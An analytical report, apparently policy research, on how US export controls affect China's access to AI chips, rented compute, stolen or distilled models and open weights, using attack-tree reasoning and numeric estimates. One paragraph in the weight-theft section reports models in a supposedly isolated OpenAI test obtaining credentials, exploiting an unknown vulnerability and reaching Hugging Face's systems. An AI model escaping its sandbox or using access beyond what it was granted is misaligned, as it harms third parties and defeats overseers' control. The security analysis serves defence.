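Domestic production is best measured by how much computing power China can add each year. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Huawei's flagship Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the two ratios, Nvidia's chips for the year would have roughly 25 times the total computing power of Huawei's.

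An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so 1.5 million of them would add about 750,000 H100 equivalents to China's existing stock. That is slightly more than the combined computing power of all the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count. Huawei can therefore fall further behind Nvidia and still supply enough chips for many large training runs.

Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, partly because US controls keep the best lithography machines from its manufacturer, SMIC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's by computing power, and that this share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Large data centres are also scarce. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the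 capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### One training run or total capacity

Suppose a Chinese developer needs 100,000 H100e for one training run. On ChinaTalk's figures, each of the four sources could nominally supply that much by itself, even at the low end of its range. Blocking the run would therefore require closing all four.

A more demanding goal changes this. Closing a source makes the goal unreachable if what remains is less than the adversary needs:

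| Computing power needed | Sources whose closure alone would be enough |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | None |
| 1.9 million H100e | Remote access |
| 2 million H100e | Remote access or domestic chips |
| 2.5 million H100e | Any of the four |

If the defender wants to reduce total capacity, closing any route helps because the routes' supplies add up. Ending remote access would remove about 36% of the total, and ending smuggling about 16%. Both shares are highly uncertain. With the other sources held at their central values, ChinaTalk's ranges give remote access a share of 25% to 50% and smuggling 7% to 36%. Using Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling puts its share at 22%. Remote access is probably the larger of the two, but the evidence is not conclusive.

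Many firms own the chips each source supplies, and most of those chips are already in use, but the calculation for a single run assumes that one developer can gather them all. The legal branch is the clearest example. To get 100,000 H100e from H20s alone, a developer would need about 670,000 of them, nearly half of all the H20s China bought. If it used only H800s, the strongest chips Nvidia sold to China before 2024, it would need 86% of them.

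Smuggled chips are also scattered. Epoch AI cites a dealer who told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. At 250 per order, it would take 160 orders to collect 40,000 Blackwells, which have the computing power of 100,000 H100s. The Supermicro case involved about 80,000 chips, so much larger shipments are possible, but nobody has shown that those chips all went to one user. Nvidia also does not service smuggled clusters, which may make large ones harder to keep running.

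Corvino estimates that the dedicated training pool of all Chinese developers together is about 128,000 H100e, made up of the country's best chips. A single run using 100,000 H100e would take nearly four fifths of that pool. Closing a source could therefore delay or shrink a large run even though the national total looks ample.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably cannot use remote capacity for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader disputed this in the comments and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The reader has the better argument about latency, because the chips that must exchange data very quickly during training can all be in one overseas data centre while the engineers work in Beijing. Distance matters more if a developer combines several rented sites into one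 cluster.

### What would happen to the supply

The 16% for smuggling also includes chips that smugglers have already delivered, which China would keep if that route closed. Closing it would stop only new arrivals, which in 2025 came to about 312,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's estimate and 480,000 by Epoch AI's. Rented capacity can disappear at once, which Patel and colleagues cite as a reason to let Chinese developers keep renting. The two percentages therefore describe different kinds of loss, since the loss from ending smuggling would be spread over years.

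These estimates do not measure how users would respond to losing a source. If remote access ended and nobody replaced it, China would lose about 1,026,000 H100e, or 36% of the total. If Beijing responded by admitting the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the net loss would fall to about 426,000 H100e, or 15%. That decision would depend on how Beijing weighs immediate computing power against its support for domestic chipmakers.

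Smuggling and renting can also begin with the same purchase. Grunewald uses Megaspeed to illustrate both, since the company rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers and US officials suspect that it sent others into China. If better inspections stopped chips from leaving Malaysia, such a company could keep them there and rent them to the same customers. If it did, remote access would rise by as much as smuggling fell, and China's total computing power would not change. A control on the original purchase would reduce both, unless the buyers found another supplier.

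## What happened when a route was closed or opened

The United States has changed its chip export rules several times since 2022, and each change gives some evidence of how Chinese buyers respond when a source of computing power closes. The method is to compare how much buyers used the other routes before and after one route became harder or easier to use.

| Date | What the United States changed | Nearest alternative for a Chinese buyer |
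|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for Nvidia's best chips | Versions with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Required licences for those versions too | The weaker H20, or smuggled chips |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Smuggled, rented or domestic chips |
| July 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 again | (Route reopened) |
| January 2026 | Began case-by-case review for the H200 | (Route reopened) |
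| 31 May 2026 | Told Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries that they need licences | Renting from a non-Chinese firm |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese firms | Smuggled, licensed or domestic chips |

### Slower and weaker chips

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s.

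An H800 has the same computing power as an H100, and an A800 has just under a third as much. Together these purchases come to about 154,000 H100e, a third of all the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate of legal imports. The rule moved buyers to a neighbouring branch of the purchase route, and they did not need to smuggle or rent. They lost efficiency on large training runs, where thousands of chips have to wait for each other's results.

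It is hard to tell how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the rule. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rule came out, and these companies would have wanted far more chips in 2023 than in 2022 with or without the rule.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security amended the rule, dropping the limit on connection speed and setting the main threshold at 4,800 TPP, which both the A800 and the H800 exceed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores just under 2,400, and sold about 1.5 million of them in China. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's computing power, so these sales totaled about 224,000 H100e. Most of them took place over about 15 months, or roughly 15,000 H100e a month, compared with about 13,000 in the year of the A800 and H800. Legal purchases therefore held roughly steady while the world's stock of AI computing power grew several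 times over. The H20 was good at running models but much worse for training than the chips it replaced.

Buyers who wanted the stronger chips had a reason to turn to smugglers, and smuggling does seem to have grown. ChinaTalk's count estimates 140,000 chips for 2024 and 312,000 H100e for 2025, but it has no figures from before the rule changed for comparison. Epoch AI's medians imply roughly 180,000 H100e in total through the end of 2024, but they don't show how much of that came before October 2023. A simple switch from legal purchases to smuggling also doesn't easily explain the later growth, because smuggling more than doubled between 2024 and 2025 although the main new restriction on buying chips in that period lasted only three months.

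### The H20 ban

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 chip in China, which in practice was a ban. In July it said it would grant licences after all. The Financial Times counted more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips that smugglers brought into China in the three months after the ban began.

Many people have cited that figure as proof that closing the legal route pushed buyers into the illegal one. A first test is to compare it with the legal sales that were lost. Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that the ban would cost it about $8 billion in H20 sales in a single quarter, so the smuggling that the newspaper found replaced about an eighth of the lost sales by value.

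The share is much larger when measured in computing power. If an H20 cost about $13,000, the lost sales came to about 615,000 chips, or 92,000 H100e. The servers in the Supermicro indictment provided 141,000 H100e for about $2.5 billion. At that price, the Financial Times's $1 billion of chips would provide about 56,000 H100e, or three fifths of the lost computing power. The share would be smaller if the Financial Times valued the chips at black-market prices, and larger if it missed many shipments.

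Both shares are based on the assumption that none of this smuggling would have happened without the ban, which is certainly wrong. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 averages 78,000 H100e per quarter, so the newspaper's count is below average for the year. Because the count is a minimum, this doesn't mean that smuggling slowed during the ban. But nobody made a matching count for the three months before April, so the $1 billion is evidence of how large the trade was but little evidence of how much the ban added. Epoch AI assumes that dealers sold more while the H20 was blocked, but that is an input to its model rather than a finding.

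Other things changed that spring. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were becoming available in large numbers, so smugglers had a much better product to offer than a year before. Demand was also rising after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January.

If the ban caused extra smuggling, lifting it in July should have reduced it. But Beijing had meanwhile begun to discourage purchases of American chips, and about November 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Legal sales never properly resumed, so there is no third period to compare with the first two.

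### Reopening the purchase route

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case review of exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. An H200 has more than six times the computing power of an H20. If buyers had been smuggling chips mainly because they could not buy good ones legally, the change should have led many of them to return to legal purchases.

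Removing one barrier in a series may change nothing if the others remain. Washington removed one barrier on the purchase route for H200s but left its other conditions in place, and Beijing's approval was still required. By November, only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China, while some 600,000 were reportedly in Hong Kong without that approval.

There is no sign that smuggling fell. By August, according to Stanciuc, US officials were saying that smugglers were moving H200s, the model that President Trump had cleared for export. Smugglers still had a reason to move them, because a smuggled H200 avoids both the American conditions and Beijing's approval. Trade data suggest that smuggling grew. Nanos and colleagues report that the average price of servers reaching China through Southeast Asia jumped in 2026, to above the average for servers going to the United States. They take this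 as a sign that more of the servers reaching China contained AI chips.

Diversion probably grew in the year the legal route reopened, though the reopening is unlikely to have caused that growth. Because so few chips came through it, the episode doesn't show whether a working legal route would draw buyers away from smugglers.

### Subsidiaries and tenants

A Chinese company can also try to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, such as one in Malaysia, and use them there. The Bureau's guidance of 31 May 2026 addressed this route and confirmed that such subsidiaries need a licence. The requirement dated from the 2023 rule, but the government's decision in 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left companies unsure which parts of the earlier regime still applied. Morrison Foerster says this uncertainty persisted from then on.

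Under the guidance, a Chinese company that could not own chips in Malaysia could still rent them there from a firm without a Chinese parent. For most purposes its engineers would hardly notice the difference, so displacement from owning to renting should be nearly complete. There are no public figures on how much Chinese companies rented before and after 31 May, so nobody can check whether it was.

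In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia chips illegally and of using such chips remotely through a party in Thailand. K3 is evidence that the overseas route mattered, but not about whether the guidance enlarged it. Training and testing a model of that size takes months, so Moonshot must have secured most of the computing power before the guidance appeared.

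The model did prompt a political response. According to Stanciuc, the Bureau's enforcement arm launched a review a few days after the accusation and began listing countries with black markets that move chips into China and, separately, countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. The second list was unusual because remote use was legal. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved a draft rule to curb sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and it was unclear whether the Bureau, whose powers cover the movement of goods, could police cloud contracts.

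### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Three months later the government tried to close the renting route anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. It also states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Bureau regulation.

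The drafters dealt with the legal difficulty by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

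"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying that by eight bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or a few hundred Blackwells. This is less than 1% of what a training run of 100,000 H100e needs.

A threshold for each building would be easy to avoid, since 132 data centres just below it could together hold 100,000 H100e. The rule therefore counts "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Sites without such links count separately. This makes the rule tighter on training, which needs chips to work closely together, than on answering users' questions, which many small clusters can do independently.

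The licence requirement also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Thailand starts with local customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, the change of use can require a licence. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of the government's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable. The public can comment until 19 January.

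Renting is only one of the routes that the rule affects:

| Provision | Route it is meant to block | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for chips in data centres serving companies from China and other embargoed countries | Remote access | Recommendation systems for online shops and social media |
| Licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Diversion, and indirectly remote access | Companies with a US headquarters or parent, if the exporter files reports |
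| Fewer ways for some chip designers to show that their chips are not controlled | Orders from foreign foundries | Designers that the US government has approved or authorised |

The licence for the five countries is the most interesting part in attack-tree terms because it controls the purchase, a step that renting and diversion can share, as in the Megaspeed case. A control on renting alone might only lead buyers to divert the same chips across the border. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, and the government threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Without these provisions, buyers could move to a sixth country.

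Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes a likely two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for non-American operators, including local ones, and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those exemptions apply only to the licence for the five countries. An American cloud company in Singapore still needs a licence for new chips if it plans to serve a Chinese company above the threshold. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the American companies' exemption depends on monthly reports.

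At least one branch stays open. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Supplying those sites from within the country involves no export.

### The first few weeks

The market began to tighten before the rule existed. The Financial Times reported on 3 November that Nvidia had told its data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan notes that the instruction was verbal and applied only to new contracts, and that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. By 9 November, black-market prices for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, had surged to $2.8 million a rack, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

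After the rule took effect, some sellers went further than either Nvidia or the government. They told neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing power) that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms. Stan (2026) reports this in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, citing two people who spoke to CNBC. The legal threshold is about 760 H100s, but a seller that cannot verify a data centre's customers may find it safer to treat it as zero.

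Thousands of B300s came up for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that GPU Mart, which sells such chips, attributed the surge to the rule. Asian data centres began to look for American customers, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month.

Existing orders were affected too. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and that banks paused loans for related projects. If these reports are right, the supply of new chips to the region's data centres shrank within about two weeks.

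Prices inside China moved in the opposite direction. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that B300 servers were openly on sale there on 26 November for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

The rule was one of several causes. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed and other firms, and Congress was preparing tougher laws, so a bank or server maker had reasons to avoid Chinese tenants that month even without the Bureau's rule. Nvidia set its own limit before the rule, though it may have acted early because it expected one.

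The evidence from these weeks also covers only new supply. Data centres that were already renting capacity to Chinese companies have until February to get their licences, so most of the roughly one million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate may still be running as before.

### What a black-market price reveals

The black-market price is the best available evidence of how hard the remaining routes are, but it is easy to misread. Ferreira's figures imply an American price of about $570,000 to $680,000 a server, so a buyer in China pays a premium of up to about $2.8 million.

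The premium has to cover the seller's full cost of getting the server into China, including the risk of losing it and the risk of prison. Sellers would not keep trading at a loss, so the premium is a ceiling on the cost of smuggling for those still in business. If many smugglers could enter the trade easily, competition would push the premium down to roughly the cost of the last server that gets through. If new smugglers can't enter quickly, existing ones can charge far more than their costs. Suppose smuggling a server costs $500,000. A premium of $2.8 million would then leave $2.3 million in profit, which would attract more smugglers until prices fell. A high premium that lasts for years is therefore better evidence that the route itself is expensive than one that lasts a few weeks, which may reflect a temporary shortage.

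A buyer who paid the premium had no cheaper route to equally useful chips. If a B300 rents for $6 an hour (an assumed figure), a server with eight of them costs about $420,000 a year to rent. The black-market price of $3.4 million would cover eight years' rent, which is longer than most operators keep a server, and even $2.8 million would cover more than six. A company that could rent without limit and didn't mind where the chips were would not have paid that much.

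Yet somebody was apparently willing to pay it on 9 November, when renting was still legal, so for some buyers renting abroad was already a poor substitute for owning chips at home. They may have needed to keep data inside China or been unable to find a provider. An attack tree that puts the two routes under one OR gate wrongly treats them as interchangeable for these buyers.

The rise from $2.8 million to $3.4 million is 21% in 17 days, but the exact number is unreliable because one headline refers to racks and the other to servers, the second figure is the top of a range, and asking prices may differ from sale prices. The direction is more believable, because the price of renting the same chip outside China was falling. If worldwide demand for B300s had been the cause, both prices should have risen. The widening gap suggests that moving computing power from the rest of the world to Chinese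 users had become harder.

The same gap also rewards smuggling. Data centres in Southeast Asia now own chips they can't easily rent to their intended customers, and buyers in China will pay several times what the chips are worth elsewhere. Some of those chips will go to American buyers, as the sellers hope, but the incentive to send the rest to China is stronger than it was in October.

### Full or partial displacement

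If every buyer who loses one route gets the same computing power by another, displacement is full and the control achieves nothing except inconvenience. If none of them do, displacement is zero. A simple supply-and-demand model gives the cases in between. Suppose that for every $1,000 rise in the price of a chip, the remaining routes supply s more chips and buyers give up on d purchases. After one route closes, the price rises until these two responses together fill the gap, so

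share displaced = s / (s + d)

The table applies this to the closure of a route that carried 10,000 chips. The numbers are invented.

| Extra supply per $1,000 (s) | Purchases given up per $1,000 (d) | Price rise | Share displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 100 | $1,000 | 99% |
| 900 | 100 | $10,000 | 90% |
| 100 | 900 | $10,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | $50,000 | 50% |

In the first row, the other routes can expand almost without limit, so buyers switch and the price hardly changes. The sharp increase in Chinese prices makes that case unlikely for November. The second and third rows have the same price rise, but displacement is 90% in one and 10% in the other. A big price rise shows that the other routes are slow to expand and that buyers are reluctant to stop buying, but finding out which effect is stronger requires counting chips.

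The black-market price also can't be used to separate the effects of the two halves of the November rule, because both raise it. Restricting rentals sends more buyers to smugglers, which increases the number of smuggled chips. The licence requirement for five countries makes chips harder for smugglers to get, which reduces that number.

Demand was growing throughout the periods for which there are counts, which makes displacement look larger than it is. Suppose smugglers bring in 100,000 chips in the year before a rule and 200,000 in the year after. If demand would have doubled smuggling anyway, none of the increase is displacement. Rising demand could explain most of the growth from 2024 to 2025. It can also hide a control's success, because China's total computing power may rise after a rule even if it would have risen much more without it.

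A control group would solve the problem, but no comparable country had the same boom without the rules. Other countries under US arms embargoes face the same restrictions, and countries without those restrictions differ from China in too many ways. The American price of a B300 is a partial substitute. Comparing it with the Chinese price removes the effect of worldwide demand, so the ratio of five or six is more informative than the $3.4 million. The comparison does not remove the effects of changes in demand within China or of Beijing's own restrictions.

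With those reservations, displacement seems to have been greatest where the alternative was nearly the same as the restricted product. After October 2022, buyers legally replaced restricted chips with the H800, which had the same computing power. After October 2023, they replaced the H800 with many more H20s and got about as much computing power as before, but not the growth they would probably have had otherwise. Based on the figures above, smuggling could have replaced at most three fifths of the computing power lost during the H20 ban, and probably much less, unless the Financial Times missed a large part of the trade.

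Fully replacing rented chips with smuggled ones would be harder still. To replace about one million rented H100e within a year, smugglers would have to bring in more than three times as many as ChinaTalk estimates for 2025, on top of what they already carry. Companies that had been renting legally would also have to start breaking the law, and some large Chinese firms would risk losing overseas businesses and American suppliers. The more plausible substitutes in the short run are legal, mainly the H200s waiting in Hong Kong and Huawei's chips. Their supply depends more on Beijing and Chinese factories than on smugglers.

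The deadline of 17 February 2027 should be a better test than any of the earlier changes, because it affects capacity that Chinese companies are already using. If the government refuses most licences and displacement is large, customs data should show a large rise in the number of expensive servers arriving from Southeast Asia in the following months, or Beijing should start approving H200s in bulk. If the government refuses most licences and displacement is small, Chinese developers will have to ration what they have, and prices inside China will stay high without a matching rise in imports. If the government grants most of the licences, the renting route will have stayed open, and the November price rises will have been caused mostly by fear.

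## Cases of models and know-how obtained without buying chips

Controls on chips and rented computing power do little to stop an adversary who copies a finished model, trains on another model's answers or carries design files out of a company. Each route skips some steps in the attack tree, but the adversary still has to complete the rest.

| What the adversary gets | What it skips | What it still needs |
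|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The chips, data and research behind the training | Chips to run the model, and another theft for each new model |
| Answers from someone else's model | Some of the research and data collection | Continued access to that model, plus chips and staff to train its own |
| Published weights | The training and the theft | Chips to run the model |
| Engineering files | Some of the design work | Chips, data, staff and time |
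| Bulk personal data | Data collection for some specialised models | Chips, staff and all other data |

### Stealing the weights

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on how AI developers could protect their weights, including government security officials and senior staff at AI companies. It lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
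- undermining the access-control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- non-trivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, which means using people inside or close to the company

These categories mostly sit under an OR gate. RAND warns that different kinds of attack can often be independent paths to the weights, so extra spending against malicious code does not make up for poor physical security. However, RAND counts a vector as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps have to follow, so some of the 38 vectors are only partial routes and belong together under an AND gate. RAND also scores each vector from 1 to 5 for its feasibility for each type of attacker. These scores are not probabilities of stealing a model, so putting them into the formula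 for parallel routes would give a meaningless result.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each one should stop. Each level includes all the controls from the levels below it, so the defences are in series.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | None specified |
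| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

Suppose the layers are independent and an attacker passes each one half the time. The attacker then gets through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. These figures apply only to a route that crosses every layer. Suppose a company has eight layers against network intrusion, but an attacker who recruits an employee faces only two. The chance that at least one route works is then just over 25%, and almost all of that comes from the employee route.

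Some of RAND's measures avoid this problem by protecting a step that many attacks share. From SL2 upwards, a company keeps track of every copy of the weights and stores them only on servers. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and almost any theft over a network has to transfer them out. At one megabyte per second, transferring two terabytes would take 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them very useful and easy to work with and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

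The cost of buying or developing attack tools is a poor guide to the risk from states, though analysts often use it to estimate how hard an attack is. RAND points out that a state can reuse tools it already has on other targets, so the next attack costs it much less.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It also thought no company could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

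RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the leading models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's model leaked in 2023, after the company shared the weights with approved researchers. The French company Mistral's model leaked in early 2024, after it shared the weights with an early customer. Neither leaker had to break into the developer's systems, so an attack tree that includes only break-ins would omit both cases.

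Most of what the public has learned about laboratories' security since then comes from the laboratories themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its model Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data. The list shows that Anthropic takes theft seriously, but not how well the controls would withstand an attack by a state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a more informative case, an accident in July 2026 in which OpenAI tested several models in an environment that it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody stole any weights, but the accident showed that OpenAI had misjudged its isolation, which is also one of the main barriers against theft.

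### Copying behaviour

A developer that distils a model gets its answers but not its weights. The new model trained on those answers has different weights, may have a different internal design, and can be much weaker on subjects the answers did not cover. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including abilities they never thought to ask about. RAND's report also covers mimicry of a model, so it lists distillation among the attacks specific to AI.

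Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to an April report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of making nearly 29 million exchanges from about 25,000 accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026).

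The US government made a broader accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The three agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies list the American models each company targeted.

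If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 900 times as many. Unless the accusations miss most of the traffic, the answers obtained by distilling American models are a tiny share of the training data a Chinese developer needs, and it has to process the rest on its own chips. Those answers can still matter a lot, because developers first train a model on an enormous amount of ordinary text and then use far fewer examples to teach it to reason or follow instructions. A stronger model's answers are very useful at that later stage.

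It is much harder to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors. Each side has an obvious reason to prefer its own answer, and neither gave a measurement.

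The House Select Committee on the CCP concludes that China could not field a competitive AI industry without imported chipmaking equipment, American chips rented abroad, imported memory and capabilities taken from American models. This treats the four as inputs to an AND gate, each of them necessary. But the Committee does not show what would happen if Chinese companies lost only the capabilities taken from American models.

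Its evidence about DeepSeek is also stronger on whether distillation happened than on how much it helped. OpenAI told the Committee that DeepSeek's R1 model had "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" like those of OpenAI's models. Some of that resemblance could come from ChatGPT answers posted on public websites, which any developer may collect by accident. A convincing test of how much distillation helped would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the American models' answers and one without, and only the Chinese developers could run it.

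Closing accounts slows distillation but rarely blocks it, because the developer keeps the answers it has already collected and can open more accounts. The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 per account, so with a limit of 100 per account, the three companies would have needed 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. That would be more expensive and easier to notice, but many paying customers would also hit the limit.

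The access step has its own OR gate, because several American companies sell similar models under different rules. The Atlantic Council reports that Google allows customers in Singapore and Hong Kong as long as they do not distil its models, while OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. Both have reportedly supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal. Anthropic restricts access in China and Hong Kong and has reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries. A customer that Anthropic turns away can try the others, but it has to learn from a different model.

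### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an adversary doesn't have to steal them and needs only enough computing power to run the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that the developer can then no longer close a user's account, see what the user asks, or take the model back.

How useful this route is depends on how good the published models are. The best test so far is Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights the company promised to publish by the end of July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results of British and American government evaluations that compared its hacking abilities with those of the leading closed models.

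| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |
| Software flaws exploited to the most severe degree, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

So K3 was well behind on these tasks, and someone who needs the very best hacking model still has a reason to steal one.

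But the gap is less reassuring for defenders than it looks. One success in ten attempts is too little evidence to pin down K3's true success rate, but if that rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, and no developer is watching the failures. The evaluators also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the table suggests. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

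K3 also shows how one company's route can help others avoid the same barriers. If the American accusations are right, Moonshot built K3 by using banned chips and distilling American models. A criminal group that downloads K3 needs to do neither, though it still needs a small cluster of chips, because even a heavily compressed copy of a model that size would fill about 18 H100s. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For K3, those were the chips and the American models' answers, because the US government cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing its own weights.

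### Licences for weights and for access

The United States has tried twice to control models directly. It first tried with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department dropped the rule before companies had to comply. The law firm Akin Gump reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told officials not to enforce it (*BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025).

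So there is no record of how the export control on model weights would have worked. Its only effect on theft could have been to increase the penalty, because someone stealing weights would not apply for a licence.

Its exemption for closed models weaker than the best published one would also have covered more models as published models improved, so a strong release from a Chinese company could have freed some American models from the US control.

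The second attempt was much more abrupt. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, as Khawam recounts. The department soon lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The weights never left Anthropic's control. The order treated using a model over the internet as an export, an interpretation that lawyers have questioned.

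For those 19 days the order closed one route almost completely, because customers who could not use the two models could not distil them either. But American customers also lost access, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning. The order also covered only one company's models, so a Chinese developer that wanted good answers from any American model could still use GPT or Gemini, and it kept whatever it had collected from Claude. The order was a strong barrier only against someone who wanted abilities specific to Mythos or Fable. That may have been the intention, because officials were reportedly worried about how well the newest models could find security flaws.

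In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the unused weights classification. Morrison Foerster report that the same rule created the licence for large data centres serving Chinese companies. On the renting route, the new licence partly replaces the old control. A cluster of 760 H100s, roughly the most that a Chinese company can rent before the licence requirement applies, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. This assumes that each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, about 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

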